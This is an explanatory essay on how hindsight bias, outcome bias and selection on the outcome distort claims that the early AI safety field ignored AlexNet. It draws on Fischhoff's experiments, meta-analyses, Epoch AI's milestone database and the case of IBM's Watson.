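# Hindsight Bias in Calling AI Milestones "Ignored"

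## What it means to call an AI milestone ignored

Histories of AI safety sometimes claim that AlexNet showed in 2012 where artificial intelligence was going, and that AI safety ignored it. AI safety here means research, policy work and organising that aim to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. AlexNet, a program that learned to label photographs, is the usual example of a capability milestone, an AI result that people treat as a step in what machines can do. Anyone who makes this claim knows how things turned out, but is judging people who had to act before they knew. The judgment may therefore be affected by hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was because one knows that it happened. The opposite mistake is also possible, which is to excuse every weak response on the ground that nobody could have known.

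### AlexNet and AI safety in 2012

AlexNet was a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units. A neural network's behaviour comes from numerical weights that a computer adjusts using examples, rather than from rules a programmer writes. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, built AlexNet with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes how they trained the network, which had 60 million parameters, on 1.3 million photographs to sort them into 1,000 categories.

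The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li developed. When completed in 2009, it was several orders of magnitude larger than any earlier image dataset, according to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025). A yearly contest using part of the collection began in 2010. Teams trained their programs on labelled photographs, then submitted guesses for new photographs whose labels the organisers withheld (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). AlexNet won the 2012 contest by a wide margin. It was a neural network, a method that had long been out of fashion. *Between the Booms*, a history in Communications of the ACM of AI research after the 1980s boom, describes neural networks as marginal until the 2010s.

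AI safety was a tiny field then, mostly separate from the people who built such systems. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* names three organisations in its summary of 2000 to 2012: the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford; and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. The investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were the key funders. The field had close ties to transhumanism, the movement for using technology to outgrow human limits. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger says most academics regarded AI safety as "very fringe" until quite recently.

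The research was largely theoretical. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes a literature in which researchers modelled a future AI as a rational agent, which always picks the action with the highest expected value for its goal, and then asked how such an agent could go wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Oxford institute, deliberately defined superintelligence in a way that fits any method of building it, so news about one method was not obviously relevant to the argument.

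Histories of a field as young as AI safety need some way to divide it into periods, and AI results offer convenient dates. Burden and colleagues put an interlude on deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) between an era of theory, which ends with Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and a modern era with more experiments. Timelines Wiki draws one boundary between 2012 and 2013 and another at the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Readers who see a breakthrough listed beside the size of the safety field will compare the two, and if the field stays small after the breakthrough, neglect looks like the explanation.

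People in the field also have a practical motive, since they want to know what it got wrong. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked each about big mistakes the community had made. Common answers included too much abstract theory and too little attention to policy. Missing AlexNet is not among the common themes in McLean's summary, but the complaint about theory is closely related.

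### Four claims in one sentence

Anyone who says that AI safety ignored AlexNet is committed to four separate claims:

1. The milestone mattered.
2. People could have recognised its significance at the time.
3. No response followed.
4. A better response was possible.

The verdict is correct only if all four claims are true, so confidence in it should be lower than confidence in each claim. Someone who gives each claim a four-in-five chance, assuming that the claims before it hold, should give the verdict about a two-in-five chance (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Anyone who responds that "nobody could have known" is denying the second claim, and needs evidence from 2012 just as the accuser does.

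Later events can settle whether the milestone mattered, because that depends on its consequences. Deep learning later produced systems that mastered Atari games and beat a world champion at Go, as well as the language models behind ChatGPT, and no document from 2012 could outweigh that evidence. Communications of the ACM notes that other neural networks also won prominent competitions, in screening molecules for potential drugs and in recognising traffic signs. AlexNet may therefore have been less the cause of the boom than its most visible early sign. It would still have mattered as a sign, since an observer in 2012 only had to see where the field was heading.

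Whether people *could* have seen AlexNet's significance is a separate question, and the answer depends on the evidence they had in 2012, not on what a language model did in 2020. It also depends on how much they would have had to foresee. Recognising AlexNet as a better way to label photographs took no foresight. Recognising that neural networks would take over most of machine learning took some, and recognising a step toward AI that could do serious harm took much more. Only the last would have given AI safety people a special reason to act. People recalling the period can easily confuse the three. In The Real AI's *Diary of a Doomer*, an AI researcher recalls of late 2012 that "the evidence was already there, for people who could see it", first about deep learning as the future of the field and then, with a "maybe", about human-level AI. That may be right, but the researcher wrote it over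 a decade later, so it cannot replace a document from the time, whose author did not yet know the outcome.

The claim that no response followed AlexNet is about what people did in the months and years after 2012, not about the later events that made it famous. Timelines Wiki records the launch of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2013 and of the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In 2016, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area, and the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out. None of these entries shows that AlexNet was the reason. Burden and colleagues credit the growth of AI safety to the attention that *Superintelligence* and the deep learning revolution together brought, so how much any single result contributed remains open. A historian needs evidence linking this growth to AlexNet before calling it a response, but can't say that nothing followed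 without explaining why the growth doesn't count.

The claim that a better response was possible is a counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what would have happened if some past condition had been different. Later events are evidence about it but don't settle it. If a safety technique from 2020 would have run on a computer from 2013, then hardware was no obstacle, but people in 2013 may still have lacked a reason to try the technique or the staff to do it. A better response must also have been a better use of those people's time than what they were already doing, judged by what they knew then.

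### Ignored by whom, for how long, and instead of what

Even a reader who accepts this breakdown can't test a claim that a milestone was ignored until the person making the claim says who ignored it. Vision researchers did not ignore AlexNet. Russakovsky and colleagues count 24 teams in the 2013 contest, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority of the 2013 entries used deep convolutional networks, the type to which AlexNet belongs. According to the Computer History Museum, very few machine learning researchers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards. Google bought the company that AlexNet's three inventors had started.

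All of these people responded to AlexNet as a technology, which doesn't show whether they considered its bearing on safety. The researcher who writes The Real AI joined the University of Montreal, then one of the leading places for deep learning, in 2013. He expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry about human extinction, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't really thought about it. He found that most hadn't thought about it. This is one person's recollection of one laboratory, but it illustrates how a group can embrace a milestone completely and give no thought to its dangers, a distinction the word "ignored" hides.

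AI safety writers, by contrast, had thought about the dangers for years but had little contact with the laboratories. Funders and governments were in different positions again, and it would be odd to hold all these groups to one standard. In 2012, an organisation that existed to look out for dangerous AI had some duty to know who was winning AI contests, but a finance ministry did not. Hardly anyone was pressing the matter on governments, either. Three of McLean's interviewees faulted the AI safety movement for having long underestimated what public support and policy could achieve.

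The length of time matters as much. The claim that a milestone was ignored until 2016 is much harder to defend than the claim that it was ignored until the end of 2013, given what Timelines Wiki lists in between. Almost anybody will seem to have ignored a milestone if the window is very short, because raising money, hiring people and writing papers all take time, and almost nobody will if it is very long, because someone eventually acts.

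Calling a milestone ignored also implies a comparison with some response that should have followed. The critic might have in mind a reading group on neural networks, one researcher moved from decision theory to deep learning, a new laboratory, or a campaign for regulation. A field with a handful of organisations could have managed the reading group, but not the response of 2023, when 28 countries signed a declaration at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. A critic who measures 2012 against 2023 is therefore asking for something that no one could have supplied at the time. A testable charge would specify who failed to do what, and when. One example is the charge that between October 2012 and the end of 2014, MIRI and its funders put no researcher onto the safety of neural networks, although they could have paid for one. That may be false, but a historian could check it.

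### Four situations behind one word

People who did quite different things can all look as if they ignored a milestone. At least four situations leave the same gap in the historical record, and they deserve different judgements.

The simplest meaning is that people did not notice the milestone. Suppose a charity has two employees who publish essays on the long-term risks of AI. They read philosophy and economics, neither of them follows computer vision, and they first hear of AlexNet from a newspaper in 2014. How far to blame them depends on whether the ImageNet contest that AlexNet won stood out from the many other things they might have followed. Important work can pass with little notice. The ImageNet dataset, for example, drew little attention for its first couple of years, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

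Other people notice a milestone and discount it. A researcher (also invented) reads the AlexNet paper in the week it appears and accepts every number in it. She thinks that labelling photographs is a matter of matching patterns and that planning will need some other method, so she goes back to her proofs. From outside, her week looks exactly like the charity's. We should judge her by whether her reasons were good ones on the evidence she had, and that would be just as true if deep learning had stalled in 2015. A theorist like Bostrom could also have reasoned that an argument about superintelligent agents of any design does not change when one design gains ground. That reason is sound, but it doesn't cover timing. A theorist who learns that powerful AI may come decades sooner has cause to reorder her work even if all her theorems still hold.

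People can also act on a milestone and leave almost no trace. An adviser to a wealthy donor might read about AlexNet, halve her estimate of the years left before human-level AI, and persuade a student to take up neural networks instead of law, all without writing anything down. She would not appear in Timelines Wiki, whose stated criteria for recent decades cover the launches of organisations, grants from Open Philanthropy, and commentary that was notable or changed the conversation. The Real AI describes a real case. Its author came across Hinton's online course in late 2012, went from expecting human-level AI in a century at least to expecting it in a couple of decades, and chose a career in deep learning largely out of worry about extinction. The exact forecasts rest on memory, though the career is a matter of fact. Someone who responded in this way did not ignore AlexNet, but anybody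 can claim afterwards to have changed their mind in private, and there is little reason to believe them without a letter, a diary or a change of job.

Finally, people may notice a milestone when there is nothing useful for them to do. For example, a civil servant in 2013 might receive a careful memo about AlexNet, believe it, and ask three experts which rule the government should write or which test it should fund. If none of them has a proposal, she might file the memo with a note to ask again in two years. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, makes an argument of this type in McLean's interviews. Other interviewees had criticised past research, particularly MIRI's, for relying on idealised models of agents. Hubinger replied that when much of that work was under way, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. That is a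 reasonable answer to the demand for experiments on such models. But anyone who claims that nothing could be done also has to rule out simpler preparation, such as training a few safety researchers in neural networks before the capable models arrived, and Hubinger's reply doesn't do that.

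## How knowing the outcome distorts judgements of the past

To decide whether people in 2012 could have recognised AlexNet's significance, a historian has to imagine not knowing what came after it. Psychologists have studied this ability since the 1970s and found that people are generally poor at it, although the size of this hindsight bias varies a good deal and some researchers have found almost none.

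### Fischhoff's experiments of 1975

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes how students at two Israeli universities read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know. One passage covered the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in November 1814, and gave reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought on ground that suited their raids, and the older British commanders had experience only of war in the plains. Other passages covered a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy.

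Fischhoff divided the readers of each passage at random into five groups. One group read the passage alone. The other four read it with an extra sentence at the end reporting how the event had turned out. For the war, the four endings were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. All the students then estimated how probable each of the four endings had been, given the passage, with the figures adding up to 100%. They also rated how relevant each fact in the passage had been to the result.

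Students were randomly assigned an ending and everything else was the same, so only the extra sentence could explain a consistent difference between the groups. Three of the four endings were false. If reading an ending had made it seem more likely only when it was true, a sceptic could have said that the passage really did point that way, or that some students half remembered the war from school.

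Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The false report of a Gurkha victory raised the estimate for that ending from 21.3% to 38.4%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, students rated an ending as more likely after reading that it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The report roughly doubled an ending's perceived odds, with the largest proportional increases for the least expected endings.

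The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students rated the relevance of a sentence saying that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" on a seven-point scale. Those who knew no ending gave it 4.3, those who believed the British had won gave it 5.8, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1. A historian who reads the 2012 ImageNet contest results today has the same advantage as the students who had read of a British victory, because she already knows which result proved important.

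None of this proves that anyone made a mistake, because an outcome is also evidence. Fischhoff and Beyth explain this with an urn that holds an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Four balls are drawn, each put back before the next draw, and two are blue, so the chance of blue on the next draw looks like 50%. The fifth ball is blue. It is now reasonable to think that the urn holds slightly more blue balls than red, and so that the chance of blue was above 50% all along. (If every mix was equally likely at first, the estimate rises from 1/2 to 4/7, or about 57%.) In the same way, the later success of deep learning is good evidence that neural networks had more potential in 2012 than most researchers believed. But it would be a mistake to judge people in 2012 as if they already had that evidence.

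Fischhoff's next two experiments tested for that mistake. In one, 80 students read the passages with endings and had to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. In 13 of 16 cases they still rated the reported ending as more likely than students who didn't know it did, and the average gap shrank only from 10.8 points to 9.2. In the other, 94 students had to guess the answers of students elsewhere who hadn't been told the ending, which is close to what a historian does when she judges what people could have seen in 2012. Those who knew an ending credited the other students with more foresight in 14 of 16 cases, by an average of 8.7 points.

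### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Later psychologists split hindsight bias into three components, which Roese and Vohs (2012) summarize in *Hindsight Bias*. Memory distortion ("I said it would happen") is a false recollection of one's own earlier judgement. Inevitability ("It had to happen") is a belief about the world. Foreseeability ("I knew it would happen") is a belief about one's own ability to predict.

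Only people who made a judgement at the time can misremember it. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, the participants tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. The AI researcher who recalls in The Real AI that the evidence was "already there" in late 2012 is open to this kind of error, whereas a historian who made no forecast in 2012 is not.

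Historians are most prone to the inevitability form of hindsight bias, the sense that an outcome was bound to happen. Once a historian knows that neural networks took over, she can point to the fast chips, the million labelled photographs and the old idea that needed both, and the result looks inevitable. According to Roese and Vohs, hindsight bias is stronger when people can tell a better story about an outcome, and the rise of deep learning makes a very good story. It is easy to move from "it had to happen" to "they should have known", which is foreseeability applied to other people, but the second does not follow from the first. As von der Beck (2018) points out in *I knew it all along*, a dissertation on hindsight bias, an event can seem inevitable without seeming foreseeable. For example, a bridge with a hidden crack may be certain to fall even though no one looking at it from the road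 could tell.

Hindsight can also distort people's judgement of when something became clear. *Hindsight Bias*, an overview of the field (Blank, Musch and Pohl, 2007), describes experiments in which people watched a blurred picture slowly come into focus. Participants who knew what the picture showed thought they had recognised it much earlier than they, or other people, really had. Arguments about ignored milestones are often about dates. For example, two historians might agree that deep learning's importance was clear by 2016 but disagree about whether it was clear in 2012.

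Motives can also reduce hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs report that people sometimes show less of it after a failure, because "I never could have seen it coming" clears them of blame. One explanation is that people say this about setbacks they controlled, and say "I just knew it" about events they only watched. If so, people who ran AI safety organisations in 2012 have a reason to overstate how unclear things were, and later critics have a reason to overstate how clear they were. The evidence on these motives is mixed, however, and some studies have found more hindsight bias after bad outcomes.

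### How strong the effect is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and rating it as more likely, which they called small. They estimated that the bias might change the decisions of at most 7 to 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome, and that it might change no decisions at all.

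Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of *d* = 0.39, where *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers). The other review's correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35, so the two reviews roughly agree. If the answers in each group follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.39 means that a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than one who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

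Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for almanac questions, which test general knowledge, than for real events, and for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. A history of AlexNet concerns a real event with consequences people care about, so the average effect of 0.39 may be too high for it.

Recent attempts to repeat the original work have produced very different results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment in which students tried to ignore the ending. With 890 participants, it found a *d* of 0.60, well above the average in the reviews. It also repeated an experiment on judgements about scientific results from *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977), and found a *d* of 0.40 with 608 participants. But *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), which registered its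 plan in advance, repeated the ignore-the-ending experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the ending and those who did not. An exploratory analysis that pooled all its comparisons gave a *d* of 0.12, which means that a person who knows the outcome would give a higher estimate than a person who doesn't only about 53% of the time.

Another result against the bias comes from scientists judging their own work. Many psychologists now preregister their studies, recording their predictions before they collect data, partly to guard against hindsight bias. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a 2026 study by Hartmut Blank and colleagues, who asked 351 presenters of conference posters how expected their results had been. Hindsight bias should have made results seem more expected to presenters who had not recorded a prediction,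 but the correlation between recording a prediction and finding the results expected was practically zero (−0.01). Blank's team, initially surprised, concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is. The presenters reported on themselves, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. It is still a notable change of view for Blank, who co-wrote the 2007 overview that called hindsight bias ubiquitous.

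Fischhoff remains more confident. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the 1975 paper, he writes that researchers have found the bias in many kinds of experiments and real-world settings, including historical analysis. The evidence as a whole supports a real effect that is usually modest and sometimes too small to detect. A shift of some ten percentage points can distort a close judgement about what people should have noticed, but correcting for it wouldn't make a clear warning obscure. These experiments therefore don't justify dismissing every criticism of the field as hindsight bias. Fischhoff's students who read no ending still gave a British victory a one-in-three chance, and a general who had made no plans for something that likely would deserve criticism.

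None of these experiments tested historians of AI. Most participants spent a few minutes on an event that meant little to them. A historian can spend months with records from the time, which should reduce the bias, but she has also known the outcome for years and heard many explanations of it, which should make it harder to set aside. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Judging a decision by its result

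Hindsight bias affects how predictable an event looks, while outcome bias affects how good a decision looks, and can appear even when everyone agrees on the odds. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in 1988 with medical cases, but their first experiment had only 20 participants. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated that experiment with 692.

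Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either the man or his physician decided to go ahead, and the operation either succeeded or failed. Participants then rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On these figures the operation was worth the risk, since it offered an average of about 13.8 more years of life (92% of 15), against ten without it. The result doesn't change that calculation, but people rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher when the operation succeeded. People who said that outcomes should not count also showed the effect (*d* = 0.64), though that estimate has a wide margin of error.

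Suppose that a donor in 2013 saw a 10% chance that neural networks would lead to dangerous AI within 20 years, and gave her money to abstract theory. One critic, affected by hindsight bias, thinks she should have said 50%. Another accepts 10% as a fair estimate for 2013 but still faults her decision because deep learning took off, which is outcome bias. Records from the time may correct the first critic by showing what well-informed people expected. They won't help the second, who already accepts the estimate and needs to ask whether a 10% chance was reason enough to fund something other than theory. Outcome bias also leads people to overrate decisions that turned out well. Someone who moved into neural networks in 2012 out of worry about AI looks wise today, and may have been, but would look much less wise if the method had stalled.

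Aiyer and colleagues found larger effects for outcome bias than most studies have found for hindsight bias, so outcome bias may be the bigger problem for a historian of AI safety. The comparison is rough because it is between ratings of decisions and estimates of probability.

### From individual judgement to written history

The students in these experiments answered questionnaires, but published history also involves sources, drafts, editors and critics, which might remove the bias. Wikipedia offers a way to check because it keeps every old version of every article. Researchers can compare versions of an article on a nuclear power station, for instance, from before and after an accident there. Von der Beck reports that most articles in such a comparison showed no trace of hindsight bias, but that later versions of articles on disasters presented information in a way that made the event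 look more likely and easier to foresee.

Von der Beck argues that Wikipedia's rules don't prevent hindsight bias, because an author can write neutrally and cite only reliable sources, yet have looked only for sources that explain what happened. In her studies, more biased writers produced more biased articles, and reading a biased article could increase the reader's bias. In *Debiasing media articles*, Nestler, Oeberst and Meuer treat this effect on readers as a reason to look for ways to reduce bias during writing. A historian of AI safety who relies on earlier histories could therefore pick up some of their hindsight bias.

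Most writers see AlexNet as a technical success, so an article about it should resemble the majority of articles, in which the comparison found no bias. A writer who expects AI to end in catastrophe sees it as the first warning before an accident, and asks what the signs were and who missed them, as people do after accidents. Von der Beck suggests that disasters produce the bias because people feel a particular need to explain them, and this writer feels the same need even though the expected disaster has not happened.

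A feared AI catastrophe may not have to happen for hindsight bias to appear. In two studies, von der Beck found that a plausible guess about what had happened produced hindsight bias about as strong as the bias that comes from definite knowledge. Her example is flight MH370, whose disappearance in 2014 people explained to themselves although nobody could confirm what had occurred. No one has tested whether the finding extends to a feared AI catastrophe, which lies in the future if it comes at all, whereas MH370 had already vanished when people began to guess. Von der Beck also notes that guessing can remind people of other possibilities, which tends to weaken the bias, so a writer who has some doubt about the feared catastrophe may be less prone to the bias than one who is certain.

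### What reduces the bias

Knowing about hindsight bias does little to prevent it. Fischhoff's retrospective concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, and Blank and colleagues described the success of warnings as limited. People in AI safety aren't immune just because many of them know the literature, including the Gurkha experiment, which Eliezer Yudkowsky retold for them in *Hindsight bias*. Expertise may not protect against the bias either. Roese and Vohs note that the 1991 review linked expertise to a smaller bias, but that the 2004 review, which defined expertise more strictly, found no link.

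Roese and Vohs favour countering hindsight bias by explaining how things could have turned out differently. In one experiment, physicians read a patient's symptoms, considered several diagnoses and then learned which was correct. Those who had to give a reason for each diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some. Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of a tenth may take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened. But across the studies that Guilbault and colleagues reviewed, attempts to reduce the bias were not associated with smaller effects. Their comparison combined many kinds of attempt, so it does not rule out that explaining alternatives works.

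People may also be better at setting an outcome aside than the early experiments suggested, if they are clearly asked to. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022) reports that people who had first judged an event with hindsight lowered their estimates when researchers then asked them to judge it as if they didn't know the outcome. Two weeks later, their judgements followed whichever answer they had given last. A historian who calls the signs obvious in a first draft may therefore become more convinced that they were. To guard against this, the historian might write down how AlexNet would have looked in October 2012 before drafting any verdict, and reread that description before finishing.

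*Hindsight* (1974), Fischhoff's plain account of the experiments, gives more practical advice. It opens with an Oregon prison warden whose staff had let a convicted murderer out on an overnight pass. The man had been a model prisoner, but he absconded, and a local newspaper declared that his record, "as we read it now", showed that no one could trust him. Fischhoff recommended looking for records of the discussion before the pass, and sending a disguised version of the case to other wardens to see whether they would have let the man out. Records from the time exist for AlexNet, but they cannot help a historian who picked the milestone only because of what it led to. Disguising the case is harder, since almost any AI expert would recognise a neural network that won an image contest in 2012.

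When no records survive, Fischhoff's crude fallback is to assume that you know less than you feel you do, and to lower the apparent likelihood of whatever happened. If knowing an outcome doubles its perceived odds, as the 1975 results suggest, a historian can correct for this by halving them. Suppose she feels that an attentive observer in 2012 had a 60% chance of predicting the rise of neural networks. Halving the odds from 3 to 2 to 3 to 4 lowers that chance to about 43%. The Brazilian result would justify a much smaller correction. Neither correction is large enough to support the claim that nobody could have known, which would require a chance near zero.

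Historians of AI rarely question their own foresight. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, did so in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, a 2016 review for Open Philanthropy. He said it was unclear to him whether critics of the optimism in the field's early decades would have persuaded him at the time, or whether he would have thought to ask the right sceptical questions. He guessed that he would have found the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's critique convincing, but he wasn't confident. Hindsight favours the sceptics of that period, because the bold forecasts failed, but it favours the believers in the case of AlexNet, a program that labelled photographs. A historian who feels sure she would have been right both times should be suspicious, since the habits of mind that would have led her to doubt the forecasts of the 1960s might well have led her to dismiss AlexNet.

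## Choosing milestones without using the outcome

Even a historian with no hindsight bias can misjudge the people of 2012 if she looks at AlexNet only because of what came after it. Choosing cases for what they later led to is called selection on the outcome, and it hides similar cases that led nowhere. She may read the 2012 contest results exactly as an observer did then, but that observer had a whole year of AI results to think about and didn't know which one historians would pick.

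### How people make lists of milestones

Few historians go through every AI result of a year. Most start from a list, and how its makers chose the entries matters a good deal. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* gives the rules for one list that other researchers draw on, a database that held 3,545 AI models in June 2026. Epoch, a research group, marks a model as notable if it meets any one of six criteria:

| Criterion | Does it depend on later information? |
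|---|---|
| Training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is higher | No |
| Best performance at the time, usually on a recognised benchmark (a standard test) | Rarely, though a benchmark may win recognition only later |
| More than a million monthly users | Somewhat, since users arrive after release |
| More than 5,000 citations | Yes |
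| Historical significance | Yes |
| Staff judgement that the model is just as notable | It can |

Citations are the simplest case, because a new paper has none. The citation threshold has also changed. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* set it at 1,000 in 2024, and another Epoch AI web page still gives that figure.

Historical significance is a more problematic criterion. Epoch AI uses it because many neural network breakthroughs performed worse than rival methods when they appeared and only later proved influential. Evidence of significance can include citations in later notable models and discussion in textbooks. The criterion is sensible for recording what mattered, but it makes for an unfair test of whether people were paying attention because it includes results that looked unimpressive at the time.

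AlexNet qualifies for Epoch AI's database without hindsight. Epoch AI recognises a benchmark if it has at least ten submissions from three research groups, and the ImageNet contest had passed that mark by the time AlexNet won it. For 1,128 of its 3,731 models, the database also lists the criteria each model met, so a historian can keep only those that qualified on cost or performance.

That still leaves out any model that nobody added to the database. Epoch AI collected its entries partly from literature reviews, historical accounts and highly cited papers, and describes its coverage as quite sparse before 2010 and only fair from 2010 to 2018. A program that set a record in 2012 and was soon forgotten is probably missing.

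Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) uses the same database for its yearly AI Index. Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the database as manually curated rather than a census, and warns that totals for past years may change between editions because Epoch keeps adding historic models. To choose its own top 100 publications, HAI started with the 150 most-cited papers of each year, and citation counts also depend on later information.

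The previous edition comes closer to a record made at the time. For Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), a steering committee picked 32 notable releases of 2024. They include o1-preview, the first of OpenAI's models for advanced reasoning, but also Inflection-2.5, Falcon Mamba and Apple Intelligence, which few people would now call turning points. Historians in 2035 will probably remember two or three of the 32. In the 2026 edition's timeline, Stanford HAI describes only four models from 2025 and gives no rule for choosing them.

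The *Timeline of AI safety* may err in the other direction, in AI safety's favor. Timelines Wiki includes some recent commentary because it changed the discussion, which nobody can know when the commentary first appears. The overview and yearly highlights name OpenAI's language programs GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT, along with the debate or activity that each set off. They don't name AlexNet, or AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go. If the timeline includes results because safety people reacted to them, readers will think the field notices milestones quickly.

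### Two turning points among forty

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 AI results look equally striking when they appear, and 2 of them become turning points. Ten years later, a historian writes about those 2. Because both looked striking at the time, she concludes that anyone paying attention should have known. But her list leaves out the 38 equally striking results that did not become turning points. People at the time saw all 40, and each had a 1 in 20 chance of becoming a turning point.

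Suppose too that an observer had time to follow up only 5 of the 40 results and had no way to tell them apart. The chance that both turning points were among the 35 he left out is 35/40 × 34/39, or about 76%. He would catch at least one only 24% of the time, and would have to follow up 12 results to have a better than even chance of doing so. An observer in his position would usually miss both, even though this looks like negligence afterwards.

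The chance that a striking result becomes a turning point depends heavily on how many results looked equally striking and how many of them succeeded. If 2 of 10 such results had become turning points, the chance would be 1 in 5, and if 2 of 100 had, it would be 1 in 50. If 8 of 40 had, it would be 1 in 5. A list of turning points alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart, because it leaves out the striking results that didn't become turning points.

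The calculation above depends mostly on the assumption that all 40 results looked equally striking. If 4 of them had beaten their rivals by a huge margin, and both turning points were among those 4, anyone who noticed the margin would have had a 1 in 2 chance of picking a turning point. A critic can therefore accept everything above and still argue that AlexNet stood out from the other striking results of its time. She may be right, but she would need to examine those other results to show it.

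### IBM's Watson

One of the others was Watson, an IBM computer system that beat the two best players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. About 15 million people watched, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*, and AI experts described the win as even more extraordinary than the 1997 chess victory of Deep Blue, another IBM machine, over Garry Kasparov. Lohr (2021), in *What Ever Happened to IBM’s Watson*, recalls that the day after the win, IBM advertised its plans to take Watson into health care, finance, law and academia. Anyone choosing the AI milestone of 2011 therefore had good reason to choose Watson's win.

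Watson led to less than people expected. In 2015 Robert Wachter, a specialist in hospital medicine, told IEEE Spectrum that he didn't think anyone would say Watson was changing the world. Darrow (2017) wrote in *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?* that Watson had generated "untold numbers of headlines" but that the profits were unclear. IBM had claimed that its cancer product could generate new insights, but an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, published in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that it created no new knowledge. By 2021, according to Lohr, IBM had settled on a humbler vision.

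Much of the difference between Watson and AlexNet became clear only when people tried to extend them to new uses. An observer could not have told them apart by their narrowness when they appeared, because IBM had tuned the winning version of Watson for a single trivia game and AlexNet's inventors had trained it only to label photographs. Watson later needed a great deal of work by hand for each new medical use, while other researchers quickly took up AlexNet's method.

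How much a result has faded also depends on when someone checks. Programs that answer open questions in ordinary language became very important about a decade after Watson, though they used a different method. A safety researcher who took Watson as a sign that such programs were coming would have been right, although wrong about the method that would produce them.

Watson is only one case, and someone who wants to excuse the field could pick disappointments as selectively as a critic picks successes. To estimate how often striking results faded, a historian would have to list every AI result praised in the year-end reviews of 2011, 2012 and 2013, and only then look up what became of each.

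### How well people pick winners at the time

Diplomatic history has a real example of the 2-in-40 problem. *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) studied nearly two million US State Department cables from 1973 to 1979. Decades later, government historians picked 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official record of American foreign policy. The diplomats had labelled their cables for secrecy, urgency and other attributes, and the researchers combined 22 of these labels into a score for how important each cable had seemed when its author sent it.

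In a test on the cables from 1979, the score flagged 770 as important. The historians had chosen 17 of those, along with 151 that the score missed. Only 2.2% of flagged cables had been chosen, but the rate for a typical cable was about 0.05%, so flagged cables were about 42 times as likely to have been chosen. The labels were informative, but still wrong about nearly every cable they singled out. They did better among the highest scores, where eight of the top ten cables from the whole period concerned major events such as the Iranian Revolution.

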